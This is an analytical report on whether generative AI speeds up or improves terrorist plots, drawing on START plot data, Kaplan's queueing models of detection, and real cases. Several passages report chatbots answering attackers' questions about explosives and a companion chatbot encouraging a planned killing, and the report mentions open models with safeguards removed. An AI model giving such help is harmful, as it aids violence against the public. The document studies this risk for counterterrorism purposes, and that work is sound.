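The best-known figures on this question come from START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief on 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. The cases come from the American Terrorism Study, the database that Smith and colleagues used. A plot counts as successful if the planners carried it out at least in part. All others count as unsuccessful, whether the police intervened, the device failed or the planners gave up. A plot's length is the time from the first known preparatory act to the planned date of the attack.

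| Measure | Range | Plots | Successful (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of preparation | Up to 21 days | 60 | 83.3 |
| | 22–90 days | 47 | 66.0 |
| | 91–120 days | 16 | 37.5 |
| | Over 120 days | 139 | 59.7 |
| Known preparatory acts | 0–2 | 147 | 68.0 |
| | 3–5 | 64 | 60.9 |
| | 6–10 | 50 | 54.0 |
| | More than 10 | 81 | 23.5 |
| People involved | 1 | 205 | 50.2 |
| | 2–3 | 132 | 60.6 |
| | 4 or more | 138 | 73.2 |

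START concluded that terrorists with a much shorter planning cycle have the best chance of success. The figures are too weak to support the assumption, made in the warnings about AI, that any planner who speeds up will improve his chances.

One problem is that the success rate falls with plot length only up to 120 days, then rises again. The low point is based on only 16 plots, and three more successes among them would have raised the rate from 37.5 to 56 per cent. Of the 202 plots longer than three weeks, 120 (59 per cent) succeeded, so the one solid contrast is between plots of up to three weeks and all longer ones. The table gives no evidence that cutting a plot from a year to six months would help the planner. Paul, the imaginary attacker whose plot a chatbot cut from nine weeks to six, would have stayed in the same row of the table.

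The short plots also differed in kind from the long ones. Smith and colleagues found that simple attacks usually take far less time to prepare than sophisticated ones. They also involve fewer preparatory acts. Figures from IUPUI, the joint campus of Indiana and Purdue universities in Indianapolis, show that only 15 per cent of the least sophisticated attacks involved six or more such acts, compared with 56 per cent of the most sophisticated. An arson with few steps is both quick to prepare and hard to get wrong. AI would make an elaborate bombing quicker to plan, but it would not make it as simple as such an arson. START did not compare fast and slow plots of the same kind, so its results cannot isolate the effect of speed.

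Investigations also distort the record. START explains that most of the known preparatory acts appear in indictments, as charges or as steps in a conspiracy. If an informant records a group for a year, prosecutors will have a long list of meetings and purchases and an early date for the first of them, whereas the record of a man who sets fire to a building and leaves few traces may contain one purchase from the day before. A plot can therefore look long and busy because the police were watching it. Sting operations add to the distortion because the police let the plot continue and make sure it fails. This could explain much of the drop to 23.5 per cent among plots with more than ten known acts.

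Because of missing dates, START could measure the length of only 262 of the 504 plots. Of these, 64.9 per cent succeeded, compared with 59.8 per cent of the 475 plots for which it knew the number of participants, so the plots with usable dates were not quite typical. START reports that all three patterns are very unlikely to be due to chance, with probabilities below one in a thousand. However, its test treats every plot as independent, and some groups in the database carried out one attack after another with the same people and methods.

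Speed may still help planners, because fewer days of preparation leave less time to make a mistake or confide in someone. But failure is more consistently related to the number of acts than to the number of days. If that holds up, exposure depends more on what a planner does than on how long he takes. AI would then help him most by making some acts unnecessary, such as meeting someone for advice, and would help him little by letting him read faster between the same purchases.

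### Group size and the missing accomplice

START found that individuals succeeded in 50.2 per cent of plots and groups of four or more in 73.2 per cent. This contradicts the usual view of lone actors and is the reverse of what Strom and colleagues found. START suggests that an attack needs roughly the same number of preparatory acts however many people take part. A lone actor has to perform them all, while a group can share them out so that no single member attracts attention. START's brief calls this explanation "largely conjecture".

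It does not fit well with the IUPUI figures, in which 54 per cent of incidents with a single planner involved two or fewer preparatory acts, while 52 per cent of those by groups of four or more involved at least six. So the larger groups prepared more, or at least left more evidence of their preparation.

A simpler explanation is the mix of cases. START included 126 plots by environmental extremists, the kind of attack on property that Strom and colleagues left out because the authorities had never foiled one. If groups were behind most of these plots, including them would have raised the success rate for groups. For example, if 64 of the 138 plots by larger groups were successful environmental attacks, the other 74 would have a success rate of 50 per cent, about the same as lone actors. Those 64 would be only about half of the environmental plots, but the true number is unknown because the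 brief does not break down group size by ideology.

If groups do have an advantage, AI might give a lone actor part of it. An accomplice can suggest ideas, spot mistakes and know things that the planner does not. A chatbot can do some of this without the risk that an accomplice will confide in a relative or turn out to be an informant. The planner would gain some of a group's competence while remaining as hard to detect as any other lone actor. Officials worry about this combination with good reason, even if AI does not make plots any shorter.

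But a chatbot replaces only some of what accomplices do. It can't collect a purchase, watch a building or contribute savings. If START is right that groups succeed because they divide the visible work, a chatbot doesn't give a lone actor that advantage, because he still has to do all of that work himself. It also doesn't stop him from talking, and a relative or shop employee can still report him even if he never asked anyone for help.

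The detections most at risk are those that began when a planner approached an informant or undercover officer. Such approaches provided the first clue in 12 of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*. Some of those planners may have wanted advice or encouragement, which they might now seek from a chatbot, but others wanted physical goods. The Fort Dix investigation ended when two of the men went to an informant's apartment to buy assault rifles. They would have needed a seller even if a chatbot had answered their questions. Dahl notes that police can gain from letting a plot run until the suspects try to acquire weapons.

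## A model of the race between attack and detection

Records of past plots can't show how much difference speed makes by itself, because the fast plots differed from the slow ones in many other ways. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the speed and keep everything else the same. Kaplan built such a model in *Terror Queues* (2010), two years before he published his 270-day estimate. It predates chatbots, but it can be used to work out what would happen if planners needed less time. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements, unless otherwise noted.

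### Plots as customers

Call centres use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to decide how many staff they need. In Kaplan's version, the customers are terrorist plots and the servers are undercover agents and informants. A plot joins the queue when somebody starts it. Service begins when an agent finds and infiltrates the plot, and ends with the arrests. An attack that nobody prevents is like a caller who hangs up before anyone answers. Unlike callers, plotters try to avoid detection and agents have to look for them, so there can be undetected plots and idle agents at the same time.

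In Kaplan's model, new plots start at random, at a steady average rate. Every free agent has the same small chance per day of finding any given plot, and an agent who finds one stays with it until the arrests. The police stop every plot they find, and every other plot ends in an attack.

In the model's main example, planners start 100 plots a year and would need a year on average to carry each one out. Each of the 30 agents takes three months on average to stop a plot after detecting it. About half of the agents are busy at any time, and they stop 60 per cent of the plots.

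### The interdiction formula

The core of the model is two rates. The attack rate, m, is the chance per unit of time that an undetected plot reaches the attack. If preparation takes a year on average, m is one per year. The detection rate, d, is the chance per unit of time that a plot still in preparation is detected.

In any short period, the chance of an attack is proportional to m and the chance of detection is proportional to d. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is detection is:

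d / (d + m)

Both rates stay constant as the plot goes on, so a plot still under way on its hundredth day is as likely to be interdicted as it was on its first, and the formula gives the overall chance of interdiction. In Kaplan's example, m is 1 and the 15 free agents together give a d of 1.5, so the chance is 1.5 / (1 + 1.5), or 60 per cent.

Suppose the police stop 80 per cent of plots, the share of Kaplan's 35 American plots that ended in arrests. Then d is four times m. If AI halves the average time planners need, m doubles and the chance of interdiction falls to 4 / (4 + 2), or 67 per cent. Out of every 100 plots, 33 then end in an attack instead of 20.

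Speed matters more where the police are already good at finding plots. If they stop 95 per cent, halving the preparation time nearly doubles the number of attacks, from 5 to 9.5 per 100 plots. If they stop only 20 per cent, attacks rise from 80 to 89. The authorities foiled almost none of the left-wing and anarchist attacks in Europol's figures, so AI could hardly have reduced the number they stopped.

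If police double the detection rate and planners get no help from AI, the chance of interdiction rises from 80 per cent to 8/9, or 89 per cent. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, reported that Kaplan gave the same figures for doubling the number of FBI agents in a talk there in December 2013. A second doubling would raise the chance only to 94 per cent, and no number of agents would bring it to 100.

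The result depends only on the ratio of d to m, so police could exactly cancel out a halving of preparation time by doubling their detection rate. That would be expensive. The number of FBI special agents working on terrorism less than doubled after the September 11 attacks, from 1,351 to 2,398, according to an FBI figure cited in Kaplan's slides on terror queues. Because only the ratio matters, a chatbot could also do as much damage by halving the detection rate, for example by replacing helpers who might have talked, as by halving the time a plot takes.

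Kaplan (2015), in *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*, asked how many agents a state needs to detect a chosen share of plots. By the simple formula, d must be 4 times m to stop 80 per cent of plots, 9 times m to stop 90 per cent and 19 times m to stop 95 per cent. Each further gain costs more than the last, so Kaplan weighed the cost of agents against the benefit of preventing attacks to find how many agents a state should hire.

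In *Optimal control of a terror queue*, Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) found that a government should deploy many agents when terrorists are moderately efficient at mounting attacks, but relatively few when they are highly efficient, because agents achieve little against them. If AI did cut planning to minutes, as Shanmugam warned, this result suggests governments should spend less on searching for plots and, presumably, more on other kinds of protection.

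### When AI shortens only part of a plot

A more realistic model divides a plot into stages, only some of which a chatbot can shorten. The simple formula treats the plot as a single activity that AI speeds up throughout.

Suppose that a plot has two stages of equal average length and that the police are equally likely to detect it in either. For 20 per cent of plots to get through both stages, about 45 per cent must get through each, since 0.447 × 0.447 is 0.20. If AI halves the average length of one stage, about 62 per cent of plots get through that stage. The number of attacks per 100 plots then rises from 20 to about 28 (0.447 × 0.618), compared with 33 when AI halves the whole plot in the simple formula.

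Other assumptions give quite different answers, even though 20 per cent of plots get through without AI in every case.

| How the plot works | What AI halves | Plots that get through (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | The whole plot | 33 |
| Two equal stages, detection possible in both | One stage | 28 |
| Two equal stages, detection possible in both | Both stages | 38 |
| Two stages, detection possible only in the second | The first stage | 20 |
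| Two stages, detection possible only in the second | The second stage | 33 |
| Every plot takes exactly the same time | The whole plot | 45 |

The last row is the worst for the police. In the one-stage model, plot lengths vary so much that many plots are over within days, and the police would miss most of those anyway. If every plot takes the same time, there are no such quick plots, and halving that time halves the police's opportunity to detect each one. Real plots probably fall in between, so the simple formula may understate the harm from AI that speeds up a whole plot.

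The fourth row is closest to Paul's case, in which the chatbot shortened the weeks he spent reading at home and the police lost no chance to stop him. It also matches a literal reading of the two-phase curve that Kaplan fitted to American plots, in which plotters can be arrested only after they have chosen a target and method. If that is right, AI that helps people choose a target faster will bring attacks forward without making them more likely to succeed.

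Kaplan's data count against the one-stage model. Under that model's constant rates, very short plots would be the most common, but the two-phase curve, in which they are rare, fitted his data better.

The one-stage model also implies that uninterrupted plots last implausibly long. With constant rates, the average time until either an arrest or an attack is 1 / (d + m). If that is 270 days and d is four times m, an uninterrupted plot would last 1,350 days on average, or about three years and eight months. Freeman and colleagues' estimate for the Fort Dix plot implies 11 to 20 months. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the police often let a plot run until it was nearly complete, so the arrest date is weak evidence of when they found it.

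### Counting steps instead of days

All of these versions assume that a planner risks detection every day. That makes sense if the danger comes from a relative who might look in his room or an informant who might hear of him. But many plots were discovered because of something the planner did, such as asking the wrong person for help. His risk then depends on how many such things he does, however long he takes.

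Suppose that an attack requires ten steps and that each carries a 15 per cent chance of exposing the plot. The chance of completing all ten undetected is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 per cent, the same starting point as before. Unlike in the simple formula, taking the same ten steps in half the time doesn't change that chance. But if AI makes three of the steps unnecessary, the chance of completing the other seven undetected is 32 per cent. That is almost as bad for the police as halving the length of the plot in the simple formula.

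This version fits better with START's finding that failure was more consistently related to the number of preparatory acts than to the number of days. It also fits how some analysts who work on police problems describe plots. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) treats a plot as a series of phases, all of which the planner must complete before the attack can succeed, and says that a suspect, especially one acting alone, is usually in only one phase at a time.

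The steps that AI could remove may not carry typical risks, however. A search that the planner would have made alone on his own computer carries little risk, so replacing it with a chatbot changes little. Asking an acquaintance for advice is riskier. If the three missing steps each carried a 30 per cent chance of exposure and the other seven about 8 per cent, the same 20 per cent of plots would go undetected without AI, but about 57 per cent would with it. The chatbot conversation could also expose the plot. If it carried the same 15 per cent risk as the other steps, removing three of ten equal steps and adding this one would leave 27 per cent of plots undetected, rather than 32 per cent.

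Speed matters again once the police need time to respond. Suppose that the planner takes one step a week and attacks straight after the tenth, and that the police need two weeks to act on a clue. Clues from the last two steps come too late, so the police can stop him only with clues from the first eight, and 27 per cent of such plots succeed. If he takes two steps a week, the police find as many clues as before, but those from the last four steps come too late, and 38 per cent of plots succeed. Kaplan's queue leaves out this delay, since he assumed that agents always stop a plot they have found.

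Whether faster planning helps attackers therefore depends on what leads to detection. In a 2013 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots*, Kaplan showed that the interdiction formula can hold without constant rates. He assumed "proportional hazards", meaning that the chance of detection at any moment is a fixed multiple of the chance of an attack at that moment, even as both rise and fall during the plot. If the multiple is 4, the odds are four to one that a plot ends in detection, whenever it ends, so the police stop 80 per cent of plots.

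Whether AI lowers the multiple depends on what exposes the planner. If his own activity does, working twice as fast doubles the daily chance of both detection and attack, and the police still stop 80 per cent of plots. If the exposure comes from people who might notice him on any given day, only the chance of an attack doubles, and the share stopped falls to 67 per cent. Most real plots probably involve both kinds of exposure. The assumption of a fixed multiple also fits badly with START's finding that the authorities learned of more than half of the plots at the earliest stage, when an attack was usually still some way off.

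### Fewer plots at once

Shorter plots should help the police in one way, because fewer will be under way at any time. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, says that the average number of customers in a system equals the number who arrive per unit of time multiplied by the average time each one stays. For plots:

ongoing plots = new plots per year × average duration in years

Kaplan applied the law to the 30 American plots he could date. They ended over a period of 9.8 years, or 3.06 a year, and lasted 0.74 years on average, so about 2.26 were in progress at any time. Adding the five plots he could not date raised the figure to 2.64. Counting plots that the planners quietly dropped would raise it further.

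The number of ongoing plots falls in proportion to their average duration. AI that halves the time planners need would shorten the average duration by less than half, because police stop most plots before they can be carried out. If d is four times m, the average time until detection or attack falls from 1/5 to 1/6 of the time an uninterrupted plot would originally have taken, a drop of 17 per cent. That would reduce Kaplan's 2.64 plots by less than half a plot across the United States.

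Kaplan's full queue also lets us calculate how much the freed agents would help. The table below takes his example of 100 plots a year and 30 agents and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Undetected plots at any time | Busy agents | Share stopped (per cent) | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's example) | 40 | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| Planners need half the time | 26 | 12 | 48 | 52 |
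| Each agent is half as likely to find a plot | 52 | 12 | 48 | 52 |
| Planners start 50 per cent more plots | 73 | 19 | 52 | 73 |

When planners need half the time, attacks rise from 40 to 52 a year, even though the number of undetected plots in progress falls by a third. An official who judged the threat by the number of plots in progress would wrongly think that it had fallen. Three agents become free, mainly because the police are catching fewer plots, and go back to searching. This limits the fall in the share of plots stopped to 48 per cent, instead of 43 per cent without them.

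The last row adds people who would not have plotted an attack without AI. A 50 per cent rise in the number of plots leads to 73 attacks a year, far more than halving preparation time does. The extra plots add attacks and keep more agents busy, so they stop a smaller share of all plots. In this example at least, the number of people AI draws into planning matters more than how fast they plan. This holds only if the newcomers are as capable as the other plotters. Kaplan's model includes no incompetent plotters, but it is doubtful that the newcomers would be equally capable.

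Freed agents would help even less where most leads are false. Kaplan extended the model to cover agents who spend time on suspects with no real plot, and illustrated it with suicide bombings in Israel. Between 2000 and 2007, the Israeli security service counted an average of 19 successful bombings a year and 66 that it had stopped, or 77.6 per cent of the total. Kaplan did not know how many agents the service had or how long the attacks took to prepare. He assumed 50 teams, three months of preparation and nine false cases for every real one. On those assumptions, about 41 teams are busy at any time, but only four of them are working on real plots.

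In the model, halving the bombers' preparation time lowers the share of plots stopped to about 64 per cent and raises the number of successful bombings from 19 to about 31 a year. Shorter plots would also free some teams sooner, but this would improve the share stopped by less than half a percentage point, because nearly all the busy teams are chasing false leads. Kaplan thought the bombers' main difficulties were choosing targets and getting the bomber past the security forces, not making the bomb, so technical advice would probably not have halved their preparation time.

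The agency may also have a bottleneck in analysis. Feinstein and Kaplan modelled an intelligence agency that divides its resources between collecting information about plots and analysing it, and showed the harm done by the backlogs that form when it collects more than it can analyse. An extra field agent helps little if nobody has yet read the relevant information.

### Where the model breaks down

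Kaplan assumed that every undetected plot leads to a successful attack, so nobody in his model fails for lack of skill. To add the skill effect, suppose that the police stop 80 per cent of plots and that half of the remaining attacks fail, so that 10 out of 100 plots succeed. If AI cuts the failure rate from a half to a quarter, 15 succeed, even though plotters prepare no faster. If AI instead halves the preparation time and the failure rate stays at a half, about 17 succeed. With these numbers the two effects are of similar size, and a count of successful attacks would not show which one had occurred.

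The two effects can also work against each other. If the more capable planners choose an attack that takes twice as long to prepare, the police stop 89 per cent of plots and only about 8 per cent succeed, even with the lower failure rate. Each attack might kill more people, however, so fewer attacks would not necessarily mean less harm.

Planners may also adapt to what the police do. *Staffing models for covert counterterrorism agencies* (Kaplan, 2013) considers how to staff an agency when terrorists choose the attack rate that suits them best. In *Differential Terror Queue Games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017), both sides adjust over time, with the terrorists changing their attack rate and the government changing its staffing. An individual planner may also spend the time that AI saves him on a more elaborate plan, in which case the plot is no shorter and may involve more steps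 that could expose him. Or a chatbot may persuade him that he is ready when he isn't, and he may attack sooner but less competently.

The 2010 model also describes a situation in which plots start and end at about the same rate year after year. When conditions change, the numbers take time to settle again. In Kaplan's main example, 95 per cent of the adjustment would take almost two years. He also simulated an agency that did not know that new plots had jumped from 100 to 150 a year. A year later, the agency would on average estimate 125 new plots a year, based on the attacks and detections it had seen. It would estimate that there were 56 undetected plots when there were really about 65. If AI caused a similar jump, official counts would understate it at first, and AI systems might have changed again before the counts caught up.

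The model is still useful despite these problems. Kaplan (2011), in *Operations Research and Intelligence Analysis*, argued that such methods don't provide "magic answers" but can suggest which unknown quantities are the most important to find out. For plots planned with AI, nearly all the quantities in the model are still unknown. Nobody has measured how much time AI saves in each stage of a plot, or how likely the police are to detect a plot in the stages that get shorter. With the same 80 per cent starting point and the same halving of time, either 20 or 33 out of 100 plots can get through, depending only on how likely detection is in those shorter stages.

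No one has measured how many risky steps a chatbot replaces, how often the conversation leads to detection, or how many people start a plot because AI makes it look feasible. The time police need to respond to a clue also matters, and agencies could probably work it out from their own files. The time a chatbot saves is harder to measure, because a chat log may show when a planner asked each question, but not how long he would have taken to find the answer without the chatbot or whether he would have kept looking.

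## Plots in which the planners used AI

Putting real numbers into Kaplan's model requires knowing what AI does for people who are preparing attacks. Researchers have so far collected a few dozen cases in which planners used AI. In most of them, the authorities have disclosed that the planner consulted a chatbot and roughly what he asked about. They have seldom disclosed when he asked, what answer he got or what he did with it.

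### Who counts the cases

ICCT has found at least eleven plots since the start of 2025 in which terrorists or other extremists used generative AI, all in Europe or North America. Its October 2026 analysis examines twelve. Because many extremists already use AI to make propaganda, ICCT excluded that use and looked at plots in which the planners had used a chatbot to help prepare for violence.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, drew on their own database of plots and attacks from that year in which the planners used AI for operational planning. They found that planners used AI to learn, to generate pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Generating a picture doesn't obviously save time and supplies no knowledge, so a case can be in the database without being evidence that AI did either. They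 also asked what benefits the perpetrators saw in AI, which may be larger than the benefits they got.

The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release for the organisation's chatbot benchmark, reports more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and "linked to more than 70 deaths". The organisation's tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism, which is one reason its total is higher than ICCT's. The death figure is the toll of attacks whose planners used AI, and it includes any victims who would have died even if the planners had used a search engine instead.

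The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes an even broader collection. For this study by the Middle East Media Research Institute, 15 contributors gathered three years of material on militant groups and their sympathisers, much of it about propaganda. The study highlights three violent incidents, including the vehicle attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, which killed 14 people. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the attacker used smart glasses to scout the French Quarter. Such glasses may contain an AI assistant, but for scouting a street they are mainly a camera. Counting the attack as AI-assisted because of the glasses would add 14 deaths that have little to do with what a chatbot can do.

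These totals overlap, so adding them would double-count, and commentators often cite the same one as if it were new evidence. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW wrote that experts, meaning Broekaert and Webber, had "confirmed" the shift from propaganda to planning. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) combined their article with interviews about the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram and concluded that terrorists were "automating operational planning". That goes well beyond the kinds of help Broekaert and Webber list, all of which leave the planning to the planner.

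AI use is known in only a small share of plots. Europol counted 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, including foiled ones, and Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 attacks and plots in the United States, for a total of 119. ICCT's eleven plots involving AI over nearly 22 months come to about six a year, or roughly one in twenty. This share is only a rough indication because the three sources define their cases differently. It is surprisingly low given that hundreds of millions of people were using the technology by then. Either planners use chatbots less than other people do, or most of their use never becomes public.

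### Six cases

The earliest of the better-known cases is that of the Singaporean 17-year-old whom Shanmugam cited. According to Singapore's Internal Security Department, he was following extremist preachers online by late 2023 and decided around June 2024 to carry out an attack in Singapore. He planned to act during the September school holidays, but officers detained him in August. A chatbot wrote his pledge and manifesto, but the department has not said when.

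On 1 January 2025, a serving US Army special forces soldier blew up a hired vehicle, which he had collected on 28 December, outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven bystanders. Police said that in the days before the explosion he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and what he could legally buy. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said he knew of no earlier US case of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

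The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 has the clearest timeline. It killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors later charged a second man with supplying him with explosive material. According to their complaint, records from an AI chat application showed the bomber researching explosives in late January, three days before the supplier came to stay. The two men then spent about two weeks experimenting in the bomber's garage, and the supplier paid for another shipment shortly before the attack. The supplier died in custody before trial, so no court tested these allegations.

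Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reported for the Associated Press that the boy allegedly shared a manifesto in WhatsApp groups, filmed the attack and asked on social media for someone to save the video for him. The boy wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and gave no political motive. Cook's article does not mention AI, but Finnish media reported that he had planned the attack for about half a year and had used ChatGPT for several months of that time. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, lists the case as one in which AI helped to draft the manifesto and prepare the attack.

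On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism found that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind the explosion had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Indian police had already arrested other members of the network, and on the day of the explosion they announced that they had seized nearly three tonnes of explosive material. Officials later suggested that the driver had panicked or set off the bomb by accident.

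In the sixth case, police arrested a Montreal teenager on 21 August 2026. It is the only one of the six in which police stopped an alleged plot in 2026, and the one with the least public information about AI.

| Case | First known step | First known AI use | End | Help sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About June 2024 | Undated | Detention, August 2024 | A pledge and a manifesto |
| Las Vegas | Late December 2024 | Days before the explosion | Explosion, 1 January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition, legal purchases |
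| Palm Springs | January 2025 or earlier | Late January 2025 | Bombing, 17 May 2025 | Explosives |
| Pirkkala | About six months before | Months before | Stabbing, 20 May 2025 | A manifesto and preparation |
| Delhi | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Explosion, 10 November 2025 | Bomb-making research |
| Montreal | Weeks before the arrest | Undisclosed | Arrest, 21 August 2026 | "Potential planning" |

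Even specialists' lists of cases differ. Wells, writing in September 2025, gives three examples of AI in support of violence: Las Vegas, Pirkkala and a man in New York who threw a homemade bomb onto subway tracks that June. The list omits Palm Springs, although prosecutors had described the chat records in that case three months earlier. The New York example depends on the man's statement after his arrest that he had "used AI" to help make the device, which may be true or may be an attempt to shift some of the blame.

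### Time, knowledge or neither

In the Singapore case, AI seems neither to have shortened the plot nor to have left less time to stop it. The chatbot may have saved the boy a few evenings of writing the pledge and the manifesto, but that would have brought the attack forward only if he had refused to act until they were ready.

The Pirkkala case looks similar, but the boy reportedly spent about six months preparing a stabbing, which takes little technical knowledge and which others have carried out on the day they thought of it. If he discussed it with a chatbot for much of that time, the conversations may have made the preparation longer and more elaborate. They may also have kept him interested in a plan he would otherwise have dropped. That would be a third kind of effect, on motivation, and an older British case suggests it is possible. On Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before OpenAI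 released ChatGPT, police arrested a man with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and its replies encouraged him. There is no sign that he learned anything useful from it or worked any faster.

In Las Vegas, AI could have saved the soldier time. If OpenAI's account is accurate, ChatGPT only gathered information that he could have found with a search engine. At most several days passed between his known questions and the explosion, so he probably saved hours. Whether ChatGPT also kept him from making mistakes depends on what he already knew about explosives after many years in the army, and the police have not published an assessment of that.

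The Palm Springs bomber is the best candidate for the skill effect. Broekaert and Clarke apparently mean him when they write that an "efilist", a person who believes that life itself is a harm, successfully used a chatbot for operational planning. But he also had an accomplice, who brought material and, according to prosecutors, worked with him for two weeks. The chatbot session took place three days before the accomplice's visit. The bomber could have learned what he needed from the chatbot, used it to prepare to learn from the accomplice, or gained nothing from it. An investigator would have to compare the chatbot's answers with the experiments in the garage and the device he finally built to determine which happened.

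Too little is known about the Delhi and Montreal cases to classify them. The Delhi plot involved several people and must have taken a long time, because gathering three tonnes of material takes more than a few days. One member's research with a chatbot could have been essential or trivial. The arrests may also have affected the timing of the explosion more than the speed of preparations did.

Some people who ask chatbots about attacks have no plot. In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old inspired by ISIS on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot, only chat logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Researchers who don't want to count intentions and questions as plots have to decide how far a person must get before he is included. Older counts of foiled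 plots have the same problem, but it matters more here because asking a chatbot a question takes less effort than buying a chemical or meeting an accomplice.

### Were these plots fast?

None of the plots with a known timeline took only minutes or hours. The Singaporean boy gave himself about three months, and the Pirkkala boy took half a year. The Palm Springs bombing came about 115 days after the bomber's first known use of AI, and he may have begun earlier. For comparison, the median in the American Terrorism Study, whose cases all predate ChatGPT, was 108 days.

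The Las Vegas explosion is the exception, coming only days after the first dated steps in the plot. But quick plots were common before AI. At least a fifth of the incidents with known lengths in START's 2016 brief took three weeks or less, and those included many simple attacks by people with far less training than the Las Vegas bomber, a special forces soldier. He may also have been thinking about an attack long before he hired the vehicle.

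These durations are weak evidence against a speed effect. The Palm Springs bomber might have needed eight months without a chatbot, in which case AI halved the length of his plot and the result still looks ordinary. Bombings with sophisticated weapons usually took longer than the median, so 115 days could be quick for an attack of that kind. Four usable timelines, none with a certain starting date, can rule out at most the literal version of the warnings, that AI cuts planning from months to an afternoon.

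The Palm Springs timeline also fits the argument that information is only one of several things a planner must wait for. Whatever the bomber learned in January, nearly four months of shipments, experiments and perhaps hesitation followed. If the chatbot saved him a week of reading, that was a small part of a plot that took at least seventeen weeks.

### Efficiency without new capability

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI but doubt that it has made them more capable. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, fairly summarises their case, which draws on the theory of affordances. An affordance is something that a tool allows a particular user to do. The theory therefore focuses on what a person planning violence can get out of a chatbot with limited money, skill and patience, rather than on everything the chatbot could do in principle. On this view,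 AI produces text and answers questions faster, but it has yet to give terrorists a kind of attack that was beyond them before. Many of the predicted uses come from imagining the worst case, and terrorists have tended to choose cheap, simple tools over advanced ones.

Wells found no case from 2025 in which AI had provided a capability or technique that the planner would have struggled to get elsewhere. Almost a year later, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, similarly concluded that several attacks and plots in 2025 involved AI, but that there was little evidence it had improved the outcome much beyond what older methods would have achieved. They point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks, because planners still had to get the materials, build something that worked and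 avoid being caught.

Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who took up AI faster and with clearer results. Criminals use it to run scams, fake identities and break into computers. Most of the work in these crimes is producing text, images or code, which AI can do. A terrorist who wants to kill people in a street can give AI a much smaller part of the job. This may explain terrorists' slow adoption of AI better than reluctance to use it, though Wells also considers ideology and the caution of older, hierarchical groups.

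Sceptics who say that AI makes planners more efficient but no more capable still accept that it speeds up plots, which is one of the two worries about AI. In Kaplan's simple formula, faster preparation is enough to raise the number of attacks, even if no planner becomes more skilled. The sceptics have a stronger case if AI mainly saves reading time at home, but the published cases contain too little evidence to show which stages it shortens, or whether it makes planners more efficient at all. Sceptics infer the efficiency gain from what AI does for journalists and office workers. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured how much time AI saves planners.

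The distinction between efficiency and capability is also less clear for people with little patience. Kempkey and colleagues observe that a manual can't answer follow-up questions or help when something goes wrong. A human mentor can do both, but he might be an informant. If a beginner carries out an attack because a chatbot explained a manual he would otherwise have given up on, Wells would be right that the information was easy to get elsewhere, but the attack would not have happened without AI. Kempkey and colleagues therefore rate a near-term rise in both the number of attempts and their success rate as "a realistic possibility", which on the British intelligence scale they use means a chance of a little under one half. They say they are judging only the direction of the change, not its size.

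### The reply from rising numbers

Those who take the threat more seriously point out that new cases keep appearing. Broekaert and Webber saw a marked increase during 2025, and by the following summer Tech Against Terrorism's tracker listed more than 30. *Guardrails Under Test* predicts that this number "will look quaint soon enough". The paper accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about what terrorists look for in a tool, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if terrorists prefer whatever is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, then AI suits them well, especially openly released models with their safeguards removed.

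AI is cheap and simple to use, which is a good reason to expect terrorists to use it, but this does not show that it makes their attacks quicker or better. A planner might use a chatbot only for small conveniences, just as he might choose a kitchen knife or a hire car because it is cheap and simple.

The article's stronger point is that arrests and prosecutions that mention AI show what people did months or years earlier, and only in cases that led to a charge. The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from plots in 2024 and 2025, whose planners used the chatbots of the time. Today's models are much more capable, so a finding that AI added little in Las Vegas is weak evidence of what it could add now. But the same delay means that nobody can yet point to cases in which the newer models made a difference.

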